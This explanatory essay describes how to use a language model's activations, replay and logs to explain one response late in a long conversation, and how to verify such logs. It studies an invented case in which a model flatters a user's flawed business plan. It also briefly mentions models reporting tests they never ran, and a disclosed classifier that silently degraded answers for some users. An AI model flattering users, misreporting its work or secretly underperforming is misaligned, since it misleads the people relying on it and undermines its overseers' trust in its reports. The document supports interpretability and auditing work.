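# Using a language model's internal activations to find out why it gave a particular response in a long conversation

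## What happens inside a model when it answers late in a long conversation?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Chat assistants and software agents (programs in which a model also takes actions, such as running code) write a reply by repeating this computation. Each time, the software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the reply is complete. An agent's conversation may include hundreds of steps on one task, and the newest Claude models can process up to a million fragments at once, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page current in December 2026.

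Late in a long conversation, a model sometimes does something unexpected, such as reporting a test it never ran or dropping an instruction it had followed for fifty turns. Anyone who wants to know why can read the saved text. With access to the model itself, they can also inspect its activations, the numbers the network computed while producing the answer. Interpretability research provides methods for reading these numbers, but the methods are hard to understand without some idea of how the computation works.

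### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads text as fragments called tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark, and each has a fixed number in the vocabulary. A chat window shows separate messages, but before each reply, software joins the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies into one string for the model. It also inserts special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. *Messages and Special Tokens*, a course page from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, states that the model has no memory of the conversation and rereads all of it every time.

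The joined string can contain text that no participant typed. In Hugging Face's example, the template for the model Llama 3.2 adds a knowledge cutoff and a current date to the system message, while the template for another model, SmolLM2, adds neither to the same short exchange. An investigator therefore needs the exact token sequence rather than a screenshot of the chat.

In an agent's conversation, the sequence also includes tool results. To use a tool, such as a web search or a weather service, the model writes a structured request and stops generating. Outside software carries out the request and adds the output to the sequence as a new message, and the model continues from there. The network processes a tool result as tokens, like any other message. Only the markers, and what the model learned about them in training, distinguish a user's sentence from a line on a web page that the agent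 fetched.

### Through the layers

Each token's number picks out one row of a large table, and that row is a list of numbers, or vector: the token's embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 of them. Every layer adds something to the vector and passes the sum on:

$$x_i^{\,l} = x_i^{\,l-1} + a_i^{\,l} + m_i^{\,l}$$

Here $x_i^{\,l-1}$ and $x_i^{\,l}$ are the vectors for the token at position $i$ before and after layer $l$. The output of the layer's attention block, $a_i^{\,l}$, brings in information from other tokens. The output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one token at a time, is $m_i^{\,l}$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the update in two steps, because the MLP's input is the vector after the attention output has been added. The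 formula leaves out the rescaling that modern models apply to the vector before each block.

The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers affect one another only through what they add to it and read from it. Whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it by writing the negative, and the paper reports hints that some components do this. So information found at layer 40 may have been written at layer 5, and information that was easy to see at layer 20 may be gone by layer 60. Any such vector, the list of numbers that a model computes at one token and one layer, is called an activation.

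The MLP multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second learned matrix to get back to the original length. Attention is more involved. A layer contains many attention heads working side by side, and their outputs add up to $a_i^{\,l}$. Each head multiplies the vector at the current token $i$ by a learned matrix to get a query, $q_i$. From every token $j$ up to and including the current one it makes a key, $k_j$, and a value, $v_j$, in the same way. It then computes a weight for each of those tokens:

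$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{s \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}}}$$

The product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the query and key match well, and $d$ is the number of entries in the key. Dividing by the sum over all positions $s$ makes the weights add up to one. This operation is called the softmax. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$, multiplied by a final learned matrix. Elhage and colleagues write that the "fundamental action of attention heads is moving information" from one token's residual stream to another's.

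### What the model computed at turn 3

The sums above run only over positions up to $i$, so nothing later in a conversation can alter the vectors at an earlier token. Hugging Face's *Caching* explains that the software can therefore store the keys and values of all earlier tokens at each layer, in what is called the key-value cache, and reuse them for each new token.

Suppose a user mentions at turn 3 that the tests for a program are unreliable. As the model processes that sentence, its layers may also infer, for instance, that a failing test need not mean the code is faulty. At turn 60 a test fails and the model ignores it. The attention heads at turn 60 use keys and values that the model computed while reading turn 3, rather than processing the old sentence again. Someone who examines only the tokens of the final answer could therefore find the conclusion but miss where the model reached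 it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a small example of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Internal components representing "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers then suppressed those components and strengthened one for "green", testing the change at different tokens. It affected the last word only when they made it at the line break. The experiment shows that activations at an earlier token can affect a later word, but over a handful of tokens rather than 57 turns, and the researchers found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Investigators have to find out case by case how often a late answer depends on earlier activations in this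 way.

Recent models depart from this textbook design in ways that matter for reading activations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on an open model with a million-token window, describes a residual stream widened into several parallel vectors. Each layer mixes these vectors together as well as adding to them. The model's attention first compresses the keys and values of earlier tokens into fewer entries, and some layers then attend to only a selection of those entries. At a million tokens, the larger version of the model needs a tenth of its predecessor's cache. Each layer also has many small "expert" networks instead of one MLP, and only a few of them process any given token.

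The team behind Kimi, another family of Chinese models, has changed how layer outputs are added together. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the scheme, in which each layer learns how much weight to give the output of every earlier layer. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the team also pairs three layers of "linear" attention with one layer that attends to the whole sequence. The linear layers compress all the tokens so far into a running state of fixed size, so they keep no separate entry for turn 3, only whatever trace of it remains in that state. Such a model still has activations at every token and every layer, but tracing one back to a particular earlier token is harder than the formulas above suggest.

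### From the last vector to a word

After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last token by one more learned matrix. This gives a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{\,z_w/T}}{\sum_v e^{\,z_v/T}}$$

Here $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 percent. At a temperature of 0.5, the top token's probability rises to about 98.2 percent.

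The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, or takes the top token every time, as the short program in Hugging Face's caching guide does. In the example at temperature 1, the second token would be drawn roughly once in nine runs, with no difference inside the model. A reply of 500 tokens involves 500 draws, and every token drawn becomes input for the rest of the conversation. A word drawn by chance at turn 3 is still part of the model's input at turn 60, just as the user's instructions are. The final layer's output at turn 3 can affect later turns only through the tokens drawn, because the attention heads in each layer read the vectors produced by the layer below, and there is no layer above the last one.

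Because the final vector is a sum, the score of any one token is also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues show how to split it into terms for the embedding, each attention head and each MLP. An investigator can use these terms to measure how much a given head added directly to the score of the token the model chose. The terms leave out indirect effects, in which one component changes what a later component computes, and these can be larger than the direct effects.

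### One short answer, token by token

OpenAI (2025) prints a complete output as token numbers in its guide to the conversation format of its open gpt-oss models, so we can follow the process in a very small example. The user asks what 2 + 2 is. The prompt ends with a marker that opens a new message and the role name "assistant", so what follows has to be the model's reply.

The output is 36 tokens long. The first three open a message in the "analysis" channel, which the format reserves for reasoning. In the next 18, the model restates the question, notes that it is simple arithmetic and writes that it should provide the answer. One token closes that message, and five more open another in the "final" channel, which is meant for the user. The next eight tokens are the answer: "2", "+", a space, "2", "=", a space, "4" and a full stop. The last token signals the software to stop.

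Just before the model produces "4", the most recent token is a space, number 220 in the vocabulary. This token occurs four times in the output and enters the network as the same embedding each time, but the next token is "2" three times and "4" once. The difference must come from the context, through attention. At the fourth space, attention heads can use information from the two 2s, the plus sign, the equals sign and the original question. The layers build up a vector that presumably gives "4" the highest score, the software samples that token, and the process repeats for the full stop.

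The model does not add the numbers anywhere in its eighteen tokens of reasoning. It writes that the problem is simple and moves on, so the addition took place inside the network. Lindsey and colleagues examined a similar hidden step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". They found internal components for "Texas" between "Dallas" and "Austin", although the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced those components with the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

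### Reasoning, summaries and gaps

Chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before or between its answers and actions. The model samples it like any other text, and later tokens can attend to it, so it can shape the answer. Whether it stays in the sequence for the next turn depends on the model. For gpt-oss, OpenAI instructs developers to drop old reasoning once the model has given a final answer, but to keep it around tool calls, because the model may still be reasoning. In the example above, the input for a follow-up question would include the model's "2 + 2 = 4." but none of the 18 tokens that preceded it. Anthropic strips earlier reasoning automatically on its older models and keeps it by default on recent ones.

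Even then, the saved conversation can differ from the text the model read. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that some models cannot use reasoning written by other models. If an application switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 in mid-conversation, the service leaves out the earlier reasoning without raising an error. The saved file still contains that reasoning, but it is encrypted, and Anthropic notes that someone inspecting a transcript cannot read it.

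Long conversations eventually outgrow the context window, and according to Anthropic, accuracy and recall decline well before that. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which Claude writes the summary and developers can keep the most recent turns word for word. Once compaction has removed turn 3, the attention heads at turn 60 have no keys or values from its tokens to look up, so turn 3 can influence the answer only through the wording of the summary and of any later turns that survive. A sentence that the summary omits may still have shaped a decision at turn 20 that affects the answer at turn 60. OpenAI also offers compaction, but its service returns an encrypted item that the company calls opaque and does not intend for people to interpret. An outside investigator who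 finds such an item in a saved conversation can tell that the model received something there, but not what it was.

### Text and numbers

Someone investigating a response afterwards has two kinds of evidence, the log and the activations. The log is the saved text of the conversation: system prompt, user turns, model turns, written reasoning, and tool calls with their results. The activations are lists of numbers, one list for every token at every layer, and they are far larger than the log. A million tokens of English text take up a few megabytes. A large model might have 100 layers and 10,000 numbers in each list, so its residual stream alone would produce a million numbers per token, or a trillion over the same conversation.

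Services do not normally keep a model's activations. Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, for example, describes holding the key-value cache in memory for five minutes or an hour and then deleting it, so an investigator usually has to recompute the activations by running the same model on the same tokens. The log of the Dallas question contains "Austin" but not "Texas", while the activations contain something that corresponds to Texas in the form of thousands of unlabelled numbers. The activations also determine how probable "Austin" was when it was sampled, which the log does not show because it records only the chosen word.

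## What would count as an explanation of one response?

In an invented conversation, a user brings a chat model a business plan for a meal-delivery company and spends sixty turns defending it. The model praises the plan, at first with reservations and later without any. At turn 61 the user asks whether it is time to approach investors, and the model replies that the plan is ready, even though the revenue forecast still assumes that no customer ever cancels.

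### Four answers to "why did it say that?"

One kind of explanation identifies the part of the conversation that prompted the reply, such as turn 48, where the user mentioned having quit a job to start the company. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes a way to look for such causes in the histories of software agents. The method tracks how the likelihood of an action changes through the history, uses those changes to pick out the pivotal steps, and then alters text within those steps to find the sentences that matter most.

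Another explanation would identify the internal state through which turn 48 influenced turn 61. The sentence about the job might have led the model to represent the user as easily hurt, or the company as a serious venture, and the log would be the same in either case.

The model can also give a reason for its response. If a user asks at turn 62, it might cite the plan's clear market and committed founder. But it produces that reason in a new computation, with the whole log available, so the reason can sound plausible whatever happened at turn 61. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues which suggest that models' written reasoning often misstates why they gave an answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes a test for cases in which a hint in a question influenced the model's answer. While the model is writing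 its explanation, researchers replace its internal representation of the hint with that of a different hint. If the explanation shifts towards the new hint more than it does after a matched change that contains nothing about either hint, then the model had access to the cause when it wrote the explanation.

Finally, an explanation could cite the training that made the model respond this way. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the common method, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, people rate them, and training shifts the model towards the kind they rated higher. Herrmann and Levinstein write that such methods make models better at "telling users what they want to hear". *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises another account, in which early training teaches a model many characters and later training selects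 and refines one of them, the helpful "Assistant". Either account might explain why the model tends to encourage people, but not why it dropped its reservations between turn 20 and turn 61, since its training was the same at both.

The philosopher David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. On that view, the sentence at turn 48, the internal state and the training can all be correct answers, because they describe different parts of the same history. The reason the model gives for its response is also a claim about that history, and it can be false.

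### Four explanations that compete

Explanations of the internal kind can exclude one another, or at least compete for credit. The model may have called the plan ready because:

- it judges the plan good;
- it expects agreement to be welcome;
- it is staying consistent with its earlier praise;
- it has taken on the role of a cheerleader.

All four explanations account for the same sentence at turn 61, but they predict different responses in slightly different conversations. If the model judges the plan good, a clear demonstration that the forecast is wrong should change its answer. If it expects agreement to be welcome, its answer should change when the user says that a harsh review would help most. If it is trying to stay consistent, it should criticise more readily when the log attributes the earlier praise to somebody else. If it is playing the role of a cheerleader, it would probably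 also praise a second, plainly worse plan that the user pasted in from a friend.

Some evidence suggests that explanations like these correspond to different states inside a model. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement (giving in to a user who is wrong) and sycophantic praise lie along distinct directions in activation space. The researchers could strengthen or weaken each behaviour without disrupting the other two. This gives some reason to hope that activations can help distinguish "it judges the plan good" from "it expects agreement to be welcome". However, the study did not cover consistency with earlier turns or roles, and its evidence from realistic conversations is stronger for agreement than for praise.

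The reply at turn 61 both agrees with the user and rates the user's work. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates adopting someone's position from evaluating their contribution, and finds that most sycophantic praise exaggerates the quality of what the user produced. An investigator who looked only for a state linked to giving in to the user might miss this kind of praise.

The length of the conversation also matters. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured how often a wrong opinion led a model to miss an exam question that it otherwise answered correctly. All three models did this more often in the multi-round version of the test than in the single-round version. The cause could be a growing expectation that the user wants agreement, or the model's consistency with what it has already said, so the result does not favour either explanation.

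### Why this and not that?

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research in philosophy and the social sciences, reports that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the other unsaid. The survey calls this alternative the foil. People rarely want all the causes of an event. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" can mean why she did not leave it closed, why she did not open the window, or why Michael did not open the door, and each version needs a different answer. The philosopher Peter Lipton points out in *Making a Difference* that oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it, because oxygen is also present when nothing burns.

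*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) examines why GPT-2 predicts one word rather than another. For example, GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The word "dog" presumably explains why the model did not write "crying", but it does much less to explain why the model did not write "walking", since dogs walk too.

In the business-plan conversation, the sixty turns of praise may be a simple explanation for why the model said "ready" rather than "not ready". General warmth towards the user would be a weaker explanation for why it said "ready" rather than "ready once you fix the forecast", because that contrast depends on how a particular flaw dropped out of consideration. If the system prompt was the same throughout, it cannot fully explain why the model said "ready" at turn 61 rather than at turn 20. The choice of foil also determines what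 the investigator should measure, which is how the probabilities of the two replies change relative to each other.

### One reply and its probability

The software picked the words at turn 61 by random draws, so we can ask either why this reply was drawn or why it was as probable as it was. Suppose the model calls the plan ready in 70% of replies given the log as it stands, but in only 40% when neutral comments replace the earlier praise. The praise then raised the probability by 30 percentage points, and this would still be true if the draw had gone the other way and the user had read "not yet". An investigator can estimate these percentages by restarting the model at turn 61 many times with each version of the log.

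It is harder to tell whether the praise changed the reply the user actually received. For simplicity, we can treat the whole reply as one draw, in which the software picks a random number between 0 and 1 and returns "ready" if the number is below 0.7. Without the praise, the cut-off would be 0.4. The user got "ready", so the number was below 0.7, and the chance that it was also below 0.4 is 0.4/0.7, or about 57 percent. There is therefore about a 43 percent chance that the reply would have been different without the praise.

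Now suppose that in the version without praise, the software returned "ready" for numbers above 0.6. The model is unchanged, and the probability of "ready" in that version is still 40 percent. But only numbers between 0.6 and 0.7 now give "ready" in both versions, so the chance that the praise made the difference rises to about 86 percent.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) deal with this problem by assuming a particular sampling rule. Under this rule, the software adds a separate random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If an investigator keeps those numbers and changes something else, such as the prompt or the model's internals, the rule determines the alternative text. A token can change only if another token has become more likely relative to it. This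 gives the 43 percent figure in the business-plan example. The Gumbel paper also shows how to infer plausible random numbers from a finished text. But unless the real software used this rule, the alternative text depends partly on an assumption about the sampler.

It is therefore usually safer to explain the change in probability. Sometimes little else can be explained. If the chance of "ready" had been 2 percent with or without the praise, the praise would explain nothing, and the user would have received an unlikely reply by chance.

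### From "the state was present" to "that is why"

Suppose an investigator examines the activations at turn 61 and finds a state S that seems to mean "the user wants agreement". To conclude that the model answered as it did because of S, the investigator needs four premises:

1. The model really encoded S.
2. The computation that produced the reply used S.
3. If S had been different, the reply, or its probability, would have been different.
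4. No rival explanation accounts for the same evidence.

Encoding is easy to establish in a weak sense. In the least demanding sense of representation in *Use and usability* (2026), an internal state represents anything it carries information about, whether or not the state affects behaviour. A person's heart rate represents excitement in this sense. It is harder to show that the information concerns S rather than something that usually accompanies S. Herrmann and Levinstein tested small classifiers that other researchers had trained to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Accuracy was over 80 percent on common facts, but fell to between 40 and 60 percent when they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The classifiers had found something that matched truth only on the original kind of sentence. Similarly, after sixty turns of praise,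 a signal that appears to mean "this plan is good" could mean only "this conversation has called the plan good many times".

*Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out two criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the activations must bear information about a property, and the system must use that information to perform its task. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) shows why the information alone is not enough. Activations at some layer may accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request because that layer causes the refusals, or because an earlier layer encodes another concept that affects both the activations and the refusals. In the business-plan example, a cheerleading role might produce both the "user wants agreement" state and the word "ready", without the state influencing the word.

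To find out whether the reply depends on S, researchers change the activations and watch the output. In an example Chalmers gives, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its activations. When they altered the activations so that a black piece on one square read as white, the network chose moves that suited a white piece there. This is better evidence than just any change in output, because the new moves matched the content of the altered state. A negative result is harder to interpret. If the expectation of a welcome and the pull of consistency were each enough to produce "ready", removing only one would leave the answer unchanged, even though both were at work.

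The last premise is the hardest to establish. Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question: whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether changing one would have changed the other in this particular case. If altering activations produces more refusals, the experiment shows that the alteration has that effect under the conditions tested, but not that the researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal. Similarly, adding a vector for "the user wants agreement" might make "ready" more likely because the vector also strengthens the cheerleading role. An experiment counts against a rival explanation only if the rival would not predict its outcome.

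For a single prompt, Joshi and colleagues allow the narrow conclusion that a particular change would have led the model to refuse on that run through the network. They warn that this may not hold for other inputs. That limit is acceptable when investigating turn 61, since only one response is at issue. But the label "the user wants agreement" came from other conversations, so the explanation still depends on the label meaning the same thing in this one.

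### What "belief" and "intention" can mean

The rival explanations use the words "judges" and "expects", which seem to imply that the model has a mind. Chalmers argues that they need not. He proposes "generalized" attitudes, which a system has because of how its states work. A thermostat can have the goal of reaching 70 degrees without having a mind. But an active concept isn't enough to show that a model has such an attitude. A model in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A feature that researchers have labelled "sycophancy" might be active whenever a model flatters someone, even if flattery isn't one of the model's goals.

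Behaviour offers another functional test. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) start from a definition by Goldstein and Lederman: a system has certain beliefs and desires if its actions can be predicted well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. They asked models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas, one of which was whether to test patients for kidney disease. Some questions called for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They used some of the answers to infer a degree of belief, a single number for each case, and then used that number to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. By this standard, a model that judges the business plan good should also forecast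 that the company will do well, bet on it at suitable odds and recommend it to an investor who has no stake in the user's feelings.

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) argues that a language model on its own only predicts which words are likely to follow others. Even a simple question-answering system built on one, he says, "does not properly speaking have beliefs", because it cannot check its words against the world that people share. He accepts belief talk as shorthand, as when people say a phone "thinks" it is in the car park. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that his argument confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some areas. They would call an internal state belief-like to the extent that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used in producing the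 output.

Shanahan's argument was about simple systems, and he left open whether others might qualify. In his later *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he considers assistants that make plans, buy things and send emails. He writes that in this narrow context "there is little to distinguish role play from authenticity". So the dispute matters less for an agent that has emailed the plan to investors than for a chat model that has only praised it.

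Even on the functional reading, "belief" may be too strong a word for turn 61. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, contrast belief with acceptance, which is treating something as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptances shift with the practical stakes. After sixty turns, "the plan is good" might be just a working assumption of the conversation. If the model withdrew it on learning that the user was about to invest their life savings, that would suggest acceptance. Friedman and Duede doubt that classifiers trained on activations can make such a fine distinction without behavioural evidence from varied settings.

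Calling something an "intention" requires still more. On an account drawn from the philosopher Michael Bratman, an intention resists reconsideration, fits with other intentions and plays a part in planning. The researcher Williams reportedly found internal states in language models that meet some of these conditions but not all. Saying that the model intended to flatter the user is therefore a stronger claim than saying that an expectation of being welcome made flattery more likely.

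It also matters whose belief it is. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers several candidates, including the model as it takes part in a single conversation and the persona it adopts there. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs changed meaningfully while it reasoned about a case, which is a practical reason to distinguish the model in one conversation from the model in general. If the same model called the business plan's forecast unrealistic in a new conversation, it would be wrong to say that the model in general believes the plan is good, but the model in the conversation that reached turn 61 could still believe it.

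## What must be kept so that the response can be examined later?

An investigator may start examining turn 61 of the business-plan conversation weeks after it took place. By then the server has discarded the model's activations. The investigator can usually recompute them, but only if somebody kept the data needed to do so.

### Why services discard activations

Take a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each vector of the residual stream. One vector per layer comes to

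$$80 \times 8{,}192 = 655{,}360$$

numbers for every token, or about 1.3 megabytes at two bytes per number. A conversation of 100,000 tokens would take up about 131 gigabytes. The token numbers themselves, at four bytes each, fit into 0.4 megabytes.

Storing all this is also mostly unnecessary, because the model's weights and the tokens determine the activations, apart from small rounding differences. The investigator can compute the activations again by running the same model on the same tokens, which is called replay. Replay is faster than the original conversation because the software already has every token and can process many of them in parallel, whereas the model originally had to produce its replies one token at a time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this often gives three to five times the throughput. The investigator can then save only the activations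 they need. For an answer of 500 tokens, the vectors from all 80 layers take up about 655 megabytes.

### What a faithful replay needs

"The same model on the same tokens" covers more than a saved chat usually contains. A faithful replay needs:

- the exact token numbers, not just the text;
- the system prompt and any other text hidden from the user;
- the written reasoning that was in the model's input at each turn;
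- tool results, exactly as the model received them;
- compaction summaries, and the point at which each one replaced the earlier turns;
- anything the software retrieved from a memory of past conversations;
- the exact version of the model, and the numerical precision at which it ran;
- any steering or filtering that was active at the time.

Token numbers matter because the same text can correspond to more than one sequence of tokens. A model might write "unreliable" as "un" and "reliable", while software that converts the saved text back into tokens produces a single token for the whole word. The replay would then run on a slightly different sequence of tokens. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a system for training agents, stores the original token numbers because the recorded conversation can otherwise drift, without producing any error, from what the model sampled.

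One long transcript may not be enough. If the software dropped old reasoning at turn 30 and compacted the conversation at turn 45, the model's input at turn 61 differs from the transcript up to that point. The investigator needs either the input to each call or a record of every change, so that the input can be rebuilt.

A user who saves the blocks of encrypted reasoning in a conversation can tell roughly how much the model reasoned, but not what it wrote. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* finds that these blocks get longer when the model reasons more, and that the service returns an error if anyone alters them.

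Filters are easy to leave out of the record. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable (the safety document released with the model) disclosed a classifier that looked for people using the model to develop frontier language models. When it detected this, the service would make the model perform worse without telling the user. Someone who replayed one of those conversations on the ordinary model would be studying a different system from the one that gave the bad answer.

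A model's responses can also depend on which company runs it. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of services that offered the open model Kimi K2. On some of them, the model's tool use was only 61 to 72 percent similar to that of a reference version. They also describe a bug in Anthropic's own service that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug stopped the sampling software from picking the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The activations would not explain such a character. A replay would give a high probability to an ordinary English word, and the mismatch with the log would suggest that the sampling software was at fault.

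The sampler's random seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws, is also worth keeping. The 43 percent figure for the business-plan reply assumed that the software adds a random number to each token's score, and Karvonen and colleagues report that most modern serving software works this way. With the seed, an investigator can recompute the actual random numbers and check whether the same draws would have produced "ready" without the earlier praise.

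### The same tokens, slightly different numbers

Even with everything on the list, a replay may not reproduce the original activations exactly. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can affect the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates the rounding with three significant digits, where 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250. In ordinary computer arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

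Rounding can differ between runs because a server processes several users' requests together, and its software splits up long sums differently depending on how many there are. Thinking Machines Lab shows that the common explanation, that the many parts of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for a model producing text, since the same batch of requests gives the same numbers every time. The rounding at turn 61 therefore depended partly on how many other people were using the service at that moment, which no user's log records.

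These differences can change the text even when the software always picks the most likely token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on the model Qwen3-235B, with no random sampling, produced 80 different outputs. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how small errors spread from layer to layer and then from one token to the next. Most of these errors have no visible effect because the most likely token stays the same. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can switch which one is picked, and all the text after it may then be different.

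Small numerical differences between runs, such as those caused by a change in batch size, cannot change the text in a replay. The software feeds in the saved tokens from the log, even where the model now gives another token a slightly higher probability. The activations will still differ slightly, which could matter if a reading falls close to the threshold between "state present" and "state absent". In that case, the investigator can repeat the replay with several batch sizes and see whether the reading changes. If the investigator instead resamples, drawing new continuations from some point in the log, the texts can diverge, but the aim there is to compare many continuations anyway.

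Models with many small expert networks are a harder case. In each layer that has experts, a router scores them and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one receives the token, and the vector may then change by much more than a rounding error. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) reports that two programs given the same weights and input can choose different experts, which widens the gap between their outputs.

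An investigator who wants to say that a particular expert produced a response needs a record of the routing, because a rerun can match the original output probabilities while using different experts. *Router Drift Control* (2026) constructs a case in which two different choices of expert give identical probabilities. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes how to save the router's choices during the original run and reuse them in a rerun. The record is fairly small. At one byte per choice, it takes 48 megabytes for 100,000 tokens in a model with 60 mixture-of-experts layers that each use 8 experts per token.

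Another remedy is to make the arithmetic independent of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote replacements for the operations that add up long lists of numbers, so that the additions happen in the same order whatever the load. The developers of SGLang, a widely used serving program, built on this work, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of mostly 25 to 45 percent. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a fixed seed controls only the random draws, not the rounding. Reproducing a sampled conversation from scratch requires both a fixed seed and batch-independent arithmetic, on the same type of chip with the same software.

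Without such measures, the match is good but imperfect. When Karvonen and colleagues used the same seed and fed in the saved tokens, the token the model would have picked matched the log more than 98 percent of the time. For one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the differences were much larger when Hugging Face software had generated the replies and vLLM replayed them. They were about as large as those caused by storing the key-value cache at reduced precision. An investigator should therefore try to replay a conversation in the software that originally ran it, even if another program is more convenient for analysis.

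### Is the log genuine?

A model computes activations for any text, including text it never wrote. If someone deleted turn 48 from the business-plan conversation, a replay would still run normally and produce a full set of activations. Karvonen and colleagues distinguish showing that a model could have had certain internal states on a text from showing that it generated the text. A dishonest company could write a reply by hand, run the model over it and supply matching activations.

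A digital signature, made when the model produces the tokens, lets anyone with the right key detect later changes. It does not show which model produced them. To test that, Karvonen and colleagues replay the log with the original seed and compute, for each token, the difference

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

Here $t^*$ is the token in the log and $\hat t$ is the token that the replay would pick. The logits are $\ell$, the temperature is $T$, and the seed determines the random numbers $g$. If the two tokens agree, the difference is zero. Rounding occasionally produces a small difference, whereas the wrong model, seed or temperature produces larger or more frequent differences. After about 300 tokens, the method could tell a model from a version compressed to four bits per weight. Because it averages over many tokens, it is better at detecting the wrong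 model than at detecting one changed word.

The same researchers also propose keeping a fingerprint of the activations to check that a replay has recovered the original internal state. During the original run, the company multiplies an activation by a random matrix that reduces thousands of numbers to, say, eight, and stores only the result. The investigator multiplies the replayed activation by the same matrix and compares the two results. Two tokens were enough to detect the four-bit version. At two bytes per number, fingerprints for all 100,000 tokens would take up only 1.6 megabytes for one layer.

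These methods require someone to run the model again. A zero-knowledge proof would let a company prove mathematically that it ran a certain model without revealing the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so a 500-token reply would take about 15 days. Researchers have narrowed this gap over the past two years, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about checking AI developers' claims. The report also covers confidential computing, in which a chip attests that it has loaded a particular model and that the code is untampered. That approach requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, and current versions are generally unsuitable for running the largest models at scale.

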